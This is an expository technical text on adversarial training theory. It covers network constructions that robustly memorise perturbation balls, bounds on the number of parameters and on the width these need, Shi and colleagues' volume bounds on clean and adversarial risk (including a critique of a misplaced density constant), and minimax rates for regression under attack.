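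In one dimension a trapezoid is already a bump, so it doesn't need the outer ReLU. The three bumps use 12 units and the teacher uses 2. With the two-ReLU switch, and two more units to carry the label sum forward, the network has 18 units in two hidden layers. A product gate accurate to 0.001 needs five squaring layers and brings the total to 73 units in seven hidden layers.

The output falls from 1 to −1 as the input goes from 2.6 to 2.7, so the slope has magnitude 20. The Lipschitz bound on the gap between adversarial and clean loss is therefore 20 × 0.3 = 6, although the hinge loss cannot exceed 2 when outputs lie between −1 and 1. Narrower edges are steeper and make the bound even looser.

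### The factor of d

In d dimensions, each bump uses 4d ReLUs for its trapezoids and one outer ReLU. Each trapezoid ReLU takes one coordinate as input, so it has one nonzero weight and one bias. The outer ReLU has 4d weights and one bias. This gives 12d + 1 nonzero parameters per training example, or about 12dn for n examples, not counting the teacher and the switch.

Shi and colleagues write this as O(n), treating d as a constant, and describe the number of parameters as only slightly larger than the sample size. For CIFAR-10 it comes to 36,865 parameters per image and 1.8 billion for the 50,000 training images. (The width they state for the second layer also leaves out the n outer ReLUs.)

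Half of the trapezoid units are unnecessary. The function

max(0, 1 − (1/τ)·Σₖ [max(0, xₖ − bₖ) + max(0, aₖ − xₖ)])

is the same bump with 2d inner ReLUs, where aₖ and bₖ are the ends of the interval in coordinate k. The factor of d remains because a cube has 2d faces and the construction spends one unit on each.

Most of the weights in this network are zero. Counting these zeros, the original version has about 4d²n + 4dn² parameters, or 33 trillion for CIFAR-10. Computing the bumps one after another reduces the count to about 6nd², or 2.8 trillion. The network is then about 3d wide and about 2n layers deep, and it carries the input forward while adding one bump every two layers.

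### Robust memorisation

Fitting every training ball exactly is called robust memorisation, and several groups have asked how small a network can be and still do this for any n inputs with any labels. The minimum size depends on ρ = 2δ/s, the ratio of the balls' diameter to the distance between classes. At ρ = 1, balls with different labels touch, and no ReLU network can fit them, because a continuous function can't take two values at the same point.

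Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) showed in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* that, without an adversary, a network only 12 units wide can fit n arbitrary labels with about √n parameters, up to logarithmic factors. No construction can improve on this by more than such factors. However, √n numbers can store n arbitrary labels only if each number has very many digits, and Vardi and colleagues prove that any network with far fewer than n parameters needs such weights.

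For balls of positive radius, *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks* (Yu, Gao and Zhang, 2024) gives a construction for every ρ below 1. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) puts its size at the order of nd² parameters, including zeros, the same order as the bump network that works one bump at a time. The paper also gives smaller networks for smaller ρ and lower bounds for the whole range. The table shows its results for ℓ2 balls and n larger than d, omitting constants, logarithms and an extra d for the input connections.

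| Ratio ρ | Enough parameters | Necessary parameters |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1/(5n√d) | √n | √n |
| 1/(5n√d) to 1/(5√d) | n·d^(1/4)·ρ^(1/2), with errors | √n |
| 1/(5√d) to 1 | n·d²·ρ⁴ | ρ²d² + √n·min{1/√(1 − ρ²), √d} |

Robustness therefore does not increase the parameter count when the balls are small enough. For n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, however, this requires ρ to be below about 7 × 10⁻⁸, which no realistic attack satisfies. At ρ = 0.3, the upper bound is about 3.8 billion parameters and the lower bound about 850,000. As ρ approaches 1, the separation limit, the bounds rise to about 470 billion and 9.4 million, which differ by a factor of about n. In the abstract of the conference version, Kim and colleagues add that the bounds match up to logarithmic factors for every ρ when d is comparable to n or larger.

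The "errors" in the middle row are a serious limitation. Kim and colleagues allow the network to mislabel part of each ball, as long as the probability of mislabelling a random point in the ball is arbitrarily small. An adversary needs only one mislabelled point in a ball, so the middle row doesn't guarantee a low adversarial training loss. Kim and colleagues can remove the errors with units that jump from 0 to 1, but ReLU networks don't have such units.

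### Where the powers of ρ come from

The upper bounds rely on a projection of the inputs from d dimensions to a smaller number m. A suitable projection multiplies the distances between training inputs by roughly √(m/d) but leaves the radius of the balls unchanged. The balls therefore stay apart only if ρ is at most about 0.4√(m/d), so m must be of order ρ²d. Fitting n balls in m dimensions takes on the order of nm² parameters, which is nd²ρ⁴ for m of order ρ²d.

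When ρ is below about 1/√d, the dimension m can be as small as log n. Kim and colleagues then lay a grid over the projected space, number its cells, and apply the method of Vardi and colleagues to the cell numbers. Each ball must lie within one cell, away from the walls, because a ReLU network can't jump from one cell number to the next. They can always shift the grid to put all n centres at least 1/(2n) of a cell's width from every wall, since n points on a circle of length 1 leave a gap of at least 1/n. Balls smaller than this margin don't reach a wall, which is why the first row of the table contains a factor of 1/n. Larger balls can cross a wall, which causes the errors in the middle row.

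The term ρ²d² in the lower bound comes from the first layer. The argument uses a training set with one input at the origin, labelled −1, and one at each of the d unit vectors e₁, …, e_d, labelled +1, so s = 1 and δ = ρ/2. The first layer has h₁ units and weight matrix W. If W sends the difference between two inputs to zero, the network gives both the same output. Because the labels differ, W must not send to zero any difference between a point in the ball around eⱼ and a point in the ball around the origin. These differences fill a ball of radius 2δ = ρ around eⱼ.

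The vectors that W does send to zero form a subspace of dimension at least d − h₁. The squared distances of e₁, …, e_d from this subspace add up to at most h₁, so at least one of them is within √(h₁/d) of it. Therefore ρ ≤ √(h₁/d), or

h₁ ≥ ρ²d.

For d = 100, the first layer needs at least 25 units at ρ = 0.5 and at least 81 at ρ = 0.9. Each unit has d weights, which gives the ρ²d² in the table.

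The other part of the lower bound comes from the VC dimension, which is at most of order P² for networks with P parameters. Kim and colleagues show that fitting balls around n inputs requires a VC dimension of at least order n/(1 − ρ²), as long as this is below nd. P must therefore be at least of order √(n/(1 − ρ²)), which at ρ = 0.99 is about 7 times its value without an adversary.

For ℓ∞ attacks, the required first-layer width rises to d once ρ exceeds ½. If h₁ is less than d, W sends some nonzero vector z to zero. Scale z so that its largest coordinate in absolute value, say the j-th, is 1. Then z/2 is within ℓ∞ distance ½ of eⱼ, so the network fails on this data set. Yu and colleagues had proved the same requirement for ρ ≥ 0.8 and n > d. With the distance of 0.21 that Shi and colleagues quote for CIFAR-10, the usual attack radius corresponds to ρ ≈ 0.3. At this ratio Kim and colleagues'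 ℓ∞ bound is again ρ²d, or about 280 units.

### Narrow networks and the separation limit

Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025), in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, fix the width instead of the number of parameters and let the depth grow. For ℓ2 balls, they prove that a width of d + 6 is enough for every ρ below 1, with a depth of order

nd·log(d/(1 − ρ)).

The depth tends to infinity as ρ approaches 1, but only logarithmically. With d = 3,072, raising ρ from 0.9 to 0.999 increases the depth by less than half. For ℓ∞ attacks whose cubes fit inside disjoint ℓ2 balls, a width of d + 4 and a depth of order nd are enough, and neither grows near the limit.

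Below width d, the permitted ratio depends on the sample size. A network of width h between 7 and d + 5 can fit any n ℓ2 balls if

ρ ≤ n^(−2/(h−6))/(4√(ed)),

where e ≈ 2.718. For n = 50,000, d = 3,072 and ρ = 0.001, a width of 28 is enough. Conversely, for widths below d, some data set defeats every network of width h if ρ > 4,832·n^(−2/h), whatever its depth. A constant width therefore can't keep ρ fixed as n grows, and this rules out robust versions of the network with 12 units per layer. The constant 4,832 makes the lower bound very weak in practice, though. With 50,000 examples it never demands more than three units.

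The "logarithmic" in the title applies only to small balls. When ρ is above about 1/√d and n exceeds d, the first-layer bound of Kim and colleagues requires the width to grow like ρ²d. Their construction achieves this up to logarithmic factors, so for large samples the necessary width is nearly settled, but the necessary number of parameters is not.

All the lower bounds concern worst-case data, such as the unit vectors above, and real images may be easier to fit. Finding a small network is a separate problem. Yu and colleagues prove that computing a robustly memorising network is NP-hard for certain simple structures. The bump network avoids this problem because we can read its weights directly off the training data, which we can't do in adversarial training. However, the bump network needs a few units for every coordinate of every example.

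## How does the volume of the perturbation balls bound the error of such a network?

With a good teacher, the bump network can err only near training inputs. In their 2024 preprint, Shi and colleagues bound its error on new data by adding up the volumes of the regions around those inputs.

In the example with three training points, the mislabelled point at 3, with δ = 0.3, made the network fail from 2.65 to 3.35. An adversary can push any input between 2.35 and 3.65 into that interval. So the network's mistakes on clean inputs fill an interval a little longer than 2δ, and the inputs open to attack fill one a little longer than 4δ. In d dimensions these intervals become cubes with volumes of about (2δ)^d and (4δ)^d, and n training examples produce at most n cubes of each size.

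### The assumptions

Let η(x) be the probability that the input x has the label +1. If η(x) is strictly between 0 and 1, the labels are noisy, meaning the same input can have either label. The best classifier picks the more likely label at every input, and its clean risk R* is the average probability of the less likely label. A training example counts as mislabelled if its recorded label is the less likely one.

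The classification theorem has five assumptions:

- **Bounded density.** The inputs lie in the unit cube, and on the set of possible inputs their probability density stays between p_min > 0 and p_max < ∞. (Shi and colleagues express this through the norms of two operators, which equal p_max and 1/p_min.)
- **Class separation.** Inputs whose likelier label is +1 are at least 2δ away, in the ℓ∞ norm, from inputs whose likelier label is −1. The adversary can move an input only to other possible inputs.
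- **Confidence.** η(x) differs from ½ by more than some ζ > 0 at every possible input. (This ζ has nothing to do with the covers used earlier.)
- **Smoothness.** η has α bounded derivatives. This affects only how large the teacher must be.
- **Spacing.** δ < q/3, so any two training inputs are more than 6δ apart.

Under these assumptions, for any edge width τ up to δ, infinitely many networks have zero adversarial hinge loss on the sample and satisfy, on average over samples,

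R(f) − R* ≤ 2·p_max·n·(2δ + 2τ)^d,

A(f) − A* ≤ 3·p_max·n·(4δ + 2τ)^d.

For small τ, the excess clean risk is therefore at most of order n(2δ)^d and the excess adversarial risk at most of order n(4δ)^d. The same bounds hold for the logistic loss, because the rescaled network's outputs have the same signs.

Whether a sample meets the spacing condition depends on where its inputs fall. The theorem covers only the samples that meet it, which matters when averaging over samples.

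### Where the two volumes come from

The teacher is a network that stays within 2ζ/3 of the function 2η(x) − 1. That function is positive where +1 is the more likely label and negative where −1 is, and by the confidence assumption it is always more than 2ζ away from zero. Outside the bumps, the product gate adds an error of at most 4ζ/3. The two errors total at most 2ζ, too little to change the sign, so the network predicts the more likely label at every possible input outside the bumps.

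The bump around a training input vanishes at distance δ + τ. Clean mistakes therefore lie in n cubes of side 2δ + 2τ. A cube of volume V has probability at most p_max·V, and predicting the less likely label at x raises the error there by |2η(x) − 1|, which is at most 1. Adding up the cubes gives

R(f) − R* ≤ p_max·n·(2δ + 2τ)^d.

This is half the bound in the theorem. Shi and colleagues replace the 0-1 loss with the hinge loss, which doubles the bound because a classifier that outputs only −1 and +1 has a hinge loss of 2 for each mistake.

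For the adversarial risk, take an input x that is more than 2δ + τ away from every training input. The adversary moves it by at most δ, so it stays outside all the bumps. It also stays in its own class, because the other class is at least 2δ away. The network then predicts the likelier label of x wherever the adversary goes, and the attack gains nothing. What remains is n cubes of side 4δ + 2τ, where the excess is at most 1, so

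A(f) − A* ≤ p_max·n·(4δ + 2τ)^d.

The theorem has a 3 here because Shi and colleagues bound the adversarial-clean gap and the excess clean risk separately and add the results.

### Only wrong labels do damage

The count above includes a full cube for every training example, which is too pessimistic. Suppose an example's recorded label is the more likely one. Then the cube of radius δ + τ around the example contains no inputs of the other class, except possibly on its surface when τ = δ. The network outputs the correct label in the inner cube. In the surrounding shell, it outputs a blend of that label and the teacher's value, which have the same sign, so it makes no mistakes anywhere in the cube.

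We can therefore replace n in both bounds with the number of mislabelled training examples, which is about nR* on average. If one label in ten is wrong, this makes the bounds a tenth as large.

If the labels have no noise, no examples are mislabelled and the excess disappears. The constructed network's clean and adversarial risks are then both 0. The theorem's upper bound does not reflect this, because it is 3·p_max·n·(4δ + 2τ)^d at every noise level.

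Zero noise doesn't protect a network with a bad teacher, though. The theorem is about what good minimisers can achieve.

### One wrong label spoils a cube of side 4δ

The lower bound applies to every network with zero adversarial hinge loss on the sample, however the network was obtained. If a training input xᵢ has likelier label +1 but recorded label −1, zero loss forces the network to predict −1 throughout the ball of radius δ around xᵢ. For any new input x within 2δ of xᵢ, the midpoint between x and xᵢ is within δ of both, so the adversary can move x to the midpoint, where the network predicts −1.

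(The midpoint must itself be a possible input, since this adversary can't leave that set. Shi and colleagues don't mention this, and it can fail if the set has holes.)

By class separation, +1 is also the more likely label for x. The attack succeeds whenever x has that label, which happens with probability η(x), while the best classifier fails on x with probability 1 − η(x). The excess at x is therefore at least 2η(x) − 1, which is more than 2ζ. This bound holds throughout the cube of side 4δ around xᵢ.

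The spacing condition keeps these cubes apart, so their volumes add up. Each has probability at least p_min·(4δ)^d if it lies wholly within the set of possible inputs. With nR* mislabelled examples on average,

A(f) − A* ≥ 2ζ·p_min·R*·n·(4δ)^d.

The argument does not depend on ReLUs, depth or the number of parameters, so it applies to any classifier that fits every training ball, including a nearest-neighbour rule.

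Shi and colleagues conclude that their construction is almost optimal, since both bounds are of order n(4δ)^d. This is right if ζ, R* and the density are fixed constants and τ is small enough. In high dimension, τ must be much smaller than δ. With d = 3,072 and τ = δ, the factor (4δ + 2τ)^d is about 10^541 times (4δ)^d. Without label noise, the lower bound is zero, so it can't show that the upper bound is close to optimal.

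They also conclude that a gap between adversarial and clean performance is inevitable, because the adversarial cubes have 2^d times the volume of the clean ones. This conclusion depends on label noise too, since the noiseless bump network has no such gap. Even with noise, the stated theorems establish the gap only if the adversarial lower bound exceeds the clean upper bound, which requires 2^d > p_max/(ζ·R*·p_min). With uniform inputs and 10% noise, that means at least five dimensions. Counting only mislabelled examples removes this restriction.

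### A constant on the wrong side of the fraction

The preprint prints the lower bound with 1/p_min instead of the p_min in the formula above. In the preprint's notation, the bound multiplies by the norm of the second operator when it should divide by it. A small example shows that the printed version is wrong. If the density on the unit square is ½ on the left half and 3/2 on the right half, then p_min = ½ and the norm is 2. A small square of area V has probability V/2 on the left and 3V/2 on the right, but the printed inequality requires at least 2V.

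If every point of the unit cube is a possible input, p_min is at most 1, and the printed bound is too large by a factor of 1/p_min². For a uniform density this factor is 1, so the mistake has no effect. But if the d coordinates are independent and each has a density with minimum ½, then p_min = 2^(−d) and the printed bound is 4^d times too large.

The proof also assumes that every cube lies inside the set of possible inputs. If a training input is at a corner of the unit cube, only a fraction 2^(−d) of its own cube lies inside. For uniform inputs, the average fraction inside is (1 − δ)^d, because an average share δ of the interval in each coordinate falls outside. With d = 2 and δ = 0.01, this is a loss of 2%. With d = 3,072 and δ = 8/255, only about 3 × 10⁻⁴³ of the average cube's volume remains.

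Neither problem affects the upper bound, and both are easy to fix, but there seems to be no corrected version. Shi and colleagues posted the preprint on 24 January 2024, and it still had only one version in April 2025. Shi's later slides, *Can we avoid robust overfitting in adversarial training?*, give both bounds only up to constant factors, so the density constant no longer appears. The ICLR 2024 website lists the work under another title, *Is robust overfitting inevitable?*, with essentially the same abstract.

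### A hundred points on a grid

We divide the unit square into 100 equal cells and put one training input at the centre of each. Neighbouring inputs are 0.1 apart, so q = 0.05, and δ = 0.01 satisfies δ < q/3 ≈ 0.017. We remove a vertical strip of width 0.02 from the middle of the square to separate the classes. Inputs are uniformly distributed on the rest, with density 1/0.98 ≈ 1.02. The more likely label is −1 on the left and +1 on the right, and 10% of labels are wrong everywhere. We take τ to be negligibly small.

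| | Clean | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Volume factor | 100 × 0.02² = 0.04 | 100 × 0.04² = 0.16 |
| Upper bound on the excess, as in the theorem | 0.082 | 0.49 |
| Upper bound, counting only mislabelled examples | 0.0033 | 0.0147 |
| Lower bound for any network with zero training loss | 0.0033 | 0.0131 |

The third row uses the expected number of mislabelled examples, 10, and the exact excess error caused by a mistake. Predicting the less likely label raises the clean error at an input from 0.1 to 0.9, an excess of 0.8. An adversary who can reach both predictions always succeeds, which raises the error to 1, an excess of 0.9. The clean entry in the last row, like the adversarial lower bound, follows from the fact that zero loss makes the network wrong throughout the ball of every mislabelled example.

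So the theorem's adversarial bound is about 33 times too large here, while the sharper count gives upper and lower bounds that are nearly equal. In the best case, memorising ten wrong labels lowers adversarial accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points.

The robust generalisation gap is much larger than that. The adversarial error on the sample is zero, so the gap equals the adversarial risk, which is 0.1 + 0.0147 ≈ 0.115. Most of it comes from label noise in the new data, which no classifier can predict.

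### Why more data makes the bound worse

When δ is fixed, the volume bound grows in proportion to the number of training examples n, so going from 100 to 200 examples would double it. The bounds from Rademacher complexity and PAC-Bayes instead shrink like 1/√n.

The 1/√n bounds concern the reliability of sample averages, which improves with n. For the volume bound, Shi and colleagues build the teacher from η itself, so it predicts the likelier label everywhere without any training data. Adding examples can then only do harm, because each one may be mislabelled, and each mislabelled example spoils one more cube. A teacher that had to learn from the data would improve as n grew, and that improvement could outweigh the damage for a while.

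This growth is limited because the spacing condition restricts how many training inputs fit in the unit square. With δ = 0.01, the inputs must be more than 0.06 apart, so at most 17 × 17 = 289 fit. The adversarial volume factor is 0.46 with 289 inputs, and the theorem doesn't apply to larger training sets.

Since q is at most n^(−1/d), the spacing condition never allows a radius above n^(−1/d)/3. At that radius the adversarial volume factor is

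n·(4δ)^d = (4/3)^d,

which exceeds 1 in every dimension. The bound is then vacuous.

Few data sets come near that limit. The corners of the unit square do, with n = 4 and q = ½ = n^(−1/2). For δ just below 1/6, the volume factor is 1.78, but three quarters of the square around each corner lies outside the unit square, and the parts inside cover only 0.44 of the unit square. For a large sample in low dimension, q can't be much more than half of n^(−1/d), and the volume factor stays below roughly (2/3)^d. On the grid, the largest permitted radius gives a volume factor of 0.44. With the theorem's constants, the bound is then 1.36, so the theorem can be vacuous in the plane even when the data satisfy every assumption.

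### A hundred random points

Real samples don't form grids. If we instead draw 100 points uniformly from the unit square and keep δ = 0.01, the two points in each of the 4,950 pairs have a probability of about 0.0135 of lying within 0.06 of each other. On average, 67 pairs violate the spacing condition, and a sample with no violations practically never occurs.

The closest pair among 100 random points is typically about 0.007 apart, so the condition would allow a radius of only about 0.0012. In general, if we ignore the edges of the cube, n uniform points have a closest pair at a distance r with (2r)^d ≈ 2/n². The condition then requires δ < r/6 and keeps the adversarial volume factor below about

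(2/n)·3^(−d).

For random data, the theorem thus applies only to radii so small that its bound is tiny, and the bound's growth with n never becomes visible.

Much of the spacing condition is there to simplify the proof. The upper bound still holds if the cubes overlap, since overlaps only reduce the total volume they cover. The capped version of the bump network reaches zero loss unless two training inputs within 2δ of each other have different recorded labels.

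In the random sample, an average of about 7.8 pairs of inputs are within 2δ = 0.02 of each other. Two inputs of the same class have different recorded labels with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so we expect about 1.4 conflicts per sample, and roughly one sample in four has none.

Counting conflicts leads to a bound that needs no density at all. Suppose the noise rate is ν everywhere, and let π be the probability that two independent inputs are within 2δ of each other. The expected number of conflicts in the sample is

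½n(n − 1)·π·2ν(1 − ν) = n(n − 1)·π·ν(1 − ν).

A new input is within 2δ of some mislabelled example with probability at most nνπ, and the excess there is at most 1 − ν. The expected excess adversarial risk of the capped bump network, for very small τ, is therefore at most nπν(1 − ν), and so

expected excess adversarial risk ≤ (expected number of conflicts)/(n − 1).

Memorised noise can add at most 1/(n − 1) to the adversarial risk if random samples have less than one conflict on average. That is about 1% for 100 points and 0.002% for 50,000. The volume bound is large on the grid because the grid's points are spaced far more evenly than random points, which allows a large radius without any conflict.

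### Photographs and the density assumption

For CIFAR-10, with n = 50,000, d = 3,072 and δ = 8/255, the adversarial volume factor is

50,000 × 0.1255^3,072 ≈ 10^(−2764).

The clean volume factor is about 10^(−3689). The theorem multiplies it by p_max, which nobody knows for photographs, so the small factor alone doesn't show that memorising wrong labels adds negligible error.

The error may not shrink with δ if the population has no density. In the toy population of the inputs 1 to 5, each input has probability 1/5, so if the training example at 3 has the wrong label, the network fails on a fifth of the population however small δ is. Photographs are closer to this case when near-copies of the same picture recur.

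Distances between images give a rough lower limit on p_max. Two independent images are within r of each other with probability at most p_max·(2r)^d. The CIFAR-10 training set contains about 1.25 billion pairs, and the closest two images from different classes are 0.212 apart. For the expected number of pairs within that distance to be at least one, p_max must be at least about 10^1136. By comparison, the closest pair among 50,000 images of uniform random noise would be about 0.92 apart.

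A distribution reaches a density of 10^1136 even when each of the 3,072 coordinates is uniform over as much as 43% of its range. To cancel the volume factor completely, p_max would have to be about 10^2764, which corresponds to each coordinate being uniform over one eighth of its range.

Photographs may well be that concentrated. The density of an image is a product with one factor per coordinate, and each factor measures how tightly the earlier coordinates constrain that one. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. If the earlier coordinates typically predicted the next one to within a sixteenth of its range in either direction, the product would exceed 10^2764 and the theorem's bound would be vacuous. And if images lie on a surface with fewer than 3,072 dimensions, p_max is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply.

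The number 10^(−2764) thus applies to the unit cube, and little can be inferred from it alone about photographs. Measured distances are a better guide because they show directly whether any test image is close enough to a wrong label to be affected. The table gives the figures Shi quotes from earlier work, along with the spacing the theorem requires.

| Data set | Radius δ | Required spacing 6δ | Closest training images from different classes | Closest test and training images from different classes |
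|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.19 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.19 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| ResImageNet | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

(Shi's slide defines separation as half the distance between classes. The MNIST entry must nevertheless be the full distance, since two images with pixel values from 0 to 1 can't be more than 1 apart.)

SVHN fails the spacing condition at the usual radius, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The other three datasets meet the condition for pairs from different classes, though CIFAR-10 does so only narrowly. Class separation, which requires only 2δ, appears to hold on all four. However, this assumption covers every possible input, so a finite sample can support it but not prove it.

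The last column helps show whether memorised noise can cause test errors. A memorised training label can cause an error on a test image only if the two images have different labels and are within 2δ + τ of each other, which is at most 3δ. On CIFAR-10, 3δ is 0.094, and the closest training and test images with different labels are 0.220 apart. The distance is also large enough on the other three data sets. Memorised labels would therefore cause no errors on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in a bump network with a perfect teacher, which suggests that they would cause errors on less than about 0.03% of the population.

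### Constructed networks and trained ones

Adversarially trained networks do far worse than this. Shi and colleagues quote a CIFAR-10 experiment in which the adversarial error fell almost to zero on the training images but stayed near 50% on test images. They suggest that robust overfitting arises partly because adversarial training spreads a wrong label from one point to a whole ball. It is hard to see this as the main cause, at least in the literal sense of the theorem, because the distances in the table put no test image within reach of such a ball. The failures must come mostly from what trained networks do away from the training balls, where the bump network follows its teacher.

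That is also where the construction assumes the most. Its teacher approximates η, so whoever builds it must already know how to classify every possible input. Adversarial training uses only the sample, so the upper bound does not apply to the networks it finds. The lower bound applies if those networks reach zero loss, but for images it is so small that it rules out almost no values of the error.

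Results about trained networks need assumptions about the training process as well as the data, and they include both positive and negative findings. Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, prove that for a particular kind of data distribution, adversarially trained two-layer networks can fit noisy labels and still generalise well under attack. *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs* approximates very wide networks by linearised ones and derives, for the squared loss, that long adversarial training makes the wide networks degenerate.

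## What changes when the network predicts a number instead of a class?

In regression the label is a number, such as a price or a temperature. The usual model is

y = m(x) + ε,

where m(x) is the average label at input x, and the noise ε has mean zero and variance σ² at every input. Under the squared loss, the clean risk of a predictor f is

R(f) = σ² + E[(f(x) − m(x))²].

The lowest clean risk is therefore R* = σ², which m attains, and the excess clean risk of f is the mean squared distance between f and m. The adversary now chooses x′ to move f(x′) as far as possible from y.

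In classification, Shi and colleagues needed class separation because a small change in output can flip the predicted class. The squared loss has no such jump. Suppose that moving an input by δ changes m by at most Lδ. The attack then raises m's error from |ε| to at most |ε| + Lδ, so

A(m) − σ² ≤ 2Lδ·E|ε| + L²δ².

This holds no matter how close together inputs with different labels are. So the regression theorems drop the class separation and confidence assumptions, and keep only bounded density, smoothness and spacing.

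The spacing requirement is harder to relax in regression than in classification, where bumps with the same label can overlap. If the noise is continuous, no two training examples have the same label, so no predictor can fit two training balls that touch. Zero adversarial training loss therefore requires δ < q.

### Fitting every ball at no cost in clean accuracy

If m has α bounded derivatives, no estimator can guarantee an excess clean risk of smaller order than n^(−2α/(2α+d)). Shi and colleagues prove that infinitely many networks with zero adversarial training loss reach this rate, up to a logarithmic factor, provided that δ < q/3 and

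nδ^d < n^(−2α/(2α+d)).

The proof reuses the bump network, but the teacher is now an ordinary least-squares network fitted to the same sample, with its outputs clipped to the range of the labels. Earlier work showed that such networks come close to the optimal rate. The bumps change the teacher only in cubes of total volume at most n(4δ)^d, and the second condition keeps the error this adds at or below the order of the teacher's own error.

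This is a real improvement on the classification theorem, whose teacher had to know the population. Here the teacher comes from the data.

For large random samples, the second condition is redundant because q shrinks like n^(−2/d), faster than the condition requires. With 10,000 random points in the unit square and α = 2, the second condition allows a radius of 0.00046, while the spacing condition typically allows only about 0.000012.

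The rate is too slow to be useful in high dimension. For d = 3,072 and α = 2, the exponent is 0.0013, so halving the excess risk takes about 10^231 times as many examples.

### Smoothness and volume

A small mean squared distance from m doesn't protect a predictor from attack, because the adversary can look for the rare inputs where the predictor is far off. For the adversarial risk, Shi and colleagues therefore return to a teacher built from m itself. They assume that m has at least two derivatives, so that a ReLU network can match its slope as well as its values. With narrow bump edges and δ < q/3, infinitely many networks with zero adversarial training loss satisfy

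A(f) − A* ≤ C√d·max{δ, n(4δ)^d},

where C doesn't depend on n, d or δ. The δ term covers inputs far from the training data, where the adversary can only move along the teacher's slope. The other is the volume term from classification.

The δ term is larger than it needs to be, at least in simple cases. Let x be uniform between 0 and 1, with m(x) = x, noise of ±0.5 with equal probability, and δ = 0.01. Then A(m) is about 0.2600, which is 0.0100 above R* = 0.25. But the lowest possible adversarial risk, A*, is also above R*, at about 0.2587. The predictor that achieves it is very nearly the line m with its first and last tenths flattened, so that its outputs run from 0.1 to 0.9. The excess adversarial risk of m is therefore only about 0.0013, and it shrinks like δ^1.5. The δ term is too large because the proof splits the excess as in classification, which leaves out the amount by which A* exceeds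 R*.

The lower bound applies to every network with zero adversarial training loss:

A(f) − A* ≥ p_min·σ²·n(4δ)^d − C′√d·δ.

The preprint again has 1/p_min in place of p_min. From anywhere in the cube of side 4δ around xᵢ, the adversary can reach a point where the network outputs yᵢ. The new label and yᵢ have independent noise, so their expected squared difference is at least 2σ², which is σ² more than the clean risk of m. The subtracted term allows for A* being larger than R*.

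### Do the upper and lower bounds match?

Shi and colleagues say that they do, in order of magnitude, when

n^(−1/(d−1)) ≤ δ < q/3 ≤ n^(−1/d)/3.

At the lower end of this interval, nδ^d equals δ, so above that point the volume term is larger. But the interval is empty unless n exceeds 3^(d(d−1)), which is 9 for d = 2, 729 for d = 3 and about 3.5 billion for d = 5. For colour images with d = 3,072, this threshold has 4.5 million digits.

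This obstacle arises partly because the comparison leaves out the factor 4^d. When the factor is included, the volume term starts to exceed δ at a smaller radius, and the interval between that radius and n^(−1/d)/3 is never empty.

The more serious problem is that δ must stay below a third of the sample's own q, and n^(−1/d) is only an upper bound on q. In two dimensions, a radius of 1/n requires all training inputs to be more than 6/n apart. A random sample of any size contains about 72 closer pairs on average, so it practically never allows a radius in the stated interval. In three or more dimensions, the expected number of such pairs grows with n, and the claim still fails for all but tiny samples when the factor 4^d is included.

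Evenly spaced inputs can satisfy the conditions. On the earlier grid of 100 points in the unit square, with inputs now drawn uniformly from the whole square, the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.0167. Suppose the noise is ±0.5, the labels lie between −1 and 1, and the smoothness norm of m is at most 1. At δ = 0.01 the lower bound is −0.017, which is uninformative. At δ = 0.016 the lower bound is 0.012. The upper bound there is about 115 with the largest constants the proof allows, but the squared loss can't exceed 4 if the outputs also lie between −1 and 1.

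A direct calculation shows that the volume term nevertheless has the right size. In the cubes around the training inputs, which cover 41% of the square, the memorised label differs from the new label by about 2σ half the time. In those cases the adversary raises the squared error from σ² to about 4σ². Otherwise the attack gains little, so the average increase in the cubes is about 1.5σ². Including the effect of m's slope, the excess adversarial risk of a bump network with a perfect teacher is at most about 0.19, and no network with zero training loss can get below about 0.08. The upper and lower bounds are therefore within a factor of three of each other here, though this is hard to see from the theorems because of their constants.

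### The best rate any estimator can reach

Minimax theory can show whether this damage is unavoidable for any robust estimator or results only from fitting every ball, because it covers all estimators, including those that don't fit the training data. The minimax rate is the best guarantee that any estimator can achieve for every m in a class.

*Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks* (Peng and Yang, 2025) measures error in the supremum norm, the largest error at any input. Under attack, this is the largest value of |f(x′) − m(x)| over all x and all x′ in the ball around x. The noise doesn't appear because f(x′) is compared with m(x), not y.

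Suppose first that we know m. An attacked input x′ could have come from any x within δ of it, so we must make the same prediction for all of them. The best prediction is halfway between the largest and smallest values of m in the ball around x′, and its worst-case error is half the difference between those values.

In practice m is unknown, so Peng and Yang estimate it by any good method and take the same midpoint of the estimate. The error under attack is then at most the estimate's largest clean error plus the unavoidable half-difference. No estimator can guarantee less than the larger of the best clean error and the half-difference, so the best guarantee is known to within a factor of two. If m has smoothness α, it is of order

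(log n/n)^(α/(2α+d)) + δ^min(1, α).

Values of α below 1 describe functions rougher than a bounded slope allows. Smoothness beyond α = 1 improves only the first term, because a function with many derivatives can still have a nonzero slope, which is enough for an adversary to change the output by perturbing the input.

In a simulation with 200 examples in two dimensions, taking the midpoint lowered the error under attack from 0.0273 to 0.0221. With a ridge penalty, which can approximate adversarial training, the error was 0.0271.

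The direction of the attack matters when m is smoother in some coordinates than in others. If the adversary can move coordinate k by up to δₖ and m has smoothness αₖ ≤ 1 there, the attack adds a term of the order of the largest δₖ^αₖ. For example, a move of 0.01 adds about 0.01 in a coordinate with smoothness 1 and about 0.1 in one with smoothness ½.

A companion paper by the same pair, *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, gives the rate for the mean squared error under attack:

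n^(−2α/(2α+d)) + δ^(2·min(1, α)).

An attack therefore does not change the rate until δ reaches a critical radius, which is n^(−α/(2α+d)) for α ≥ 1 and n^(−1/(2α+d)) for α ≤ 1. With n = 10,000, d = 2 and α = 2, the clean term is about 0.002 and the critical radius about 0.046, ignoring constants. For the same n and d, the critical radius is largest at α = 1, where it is 0.1. It is smaller for rougher functions because a small change in the input already changes m a lot, and smaller for smoother functions because the clean error is so low that even a weak attack adds noticeably to it.

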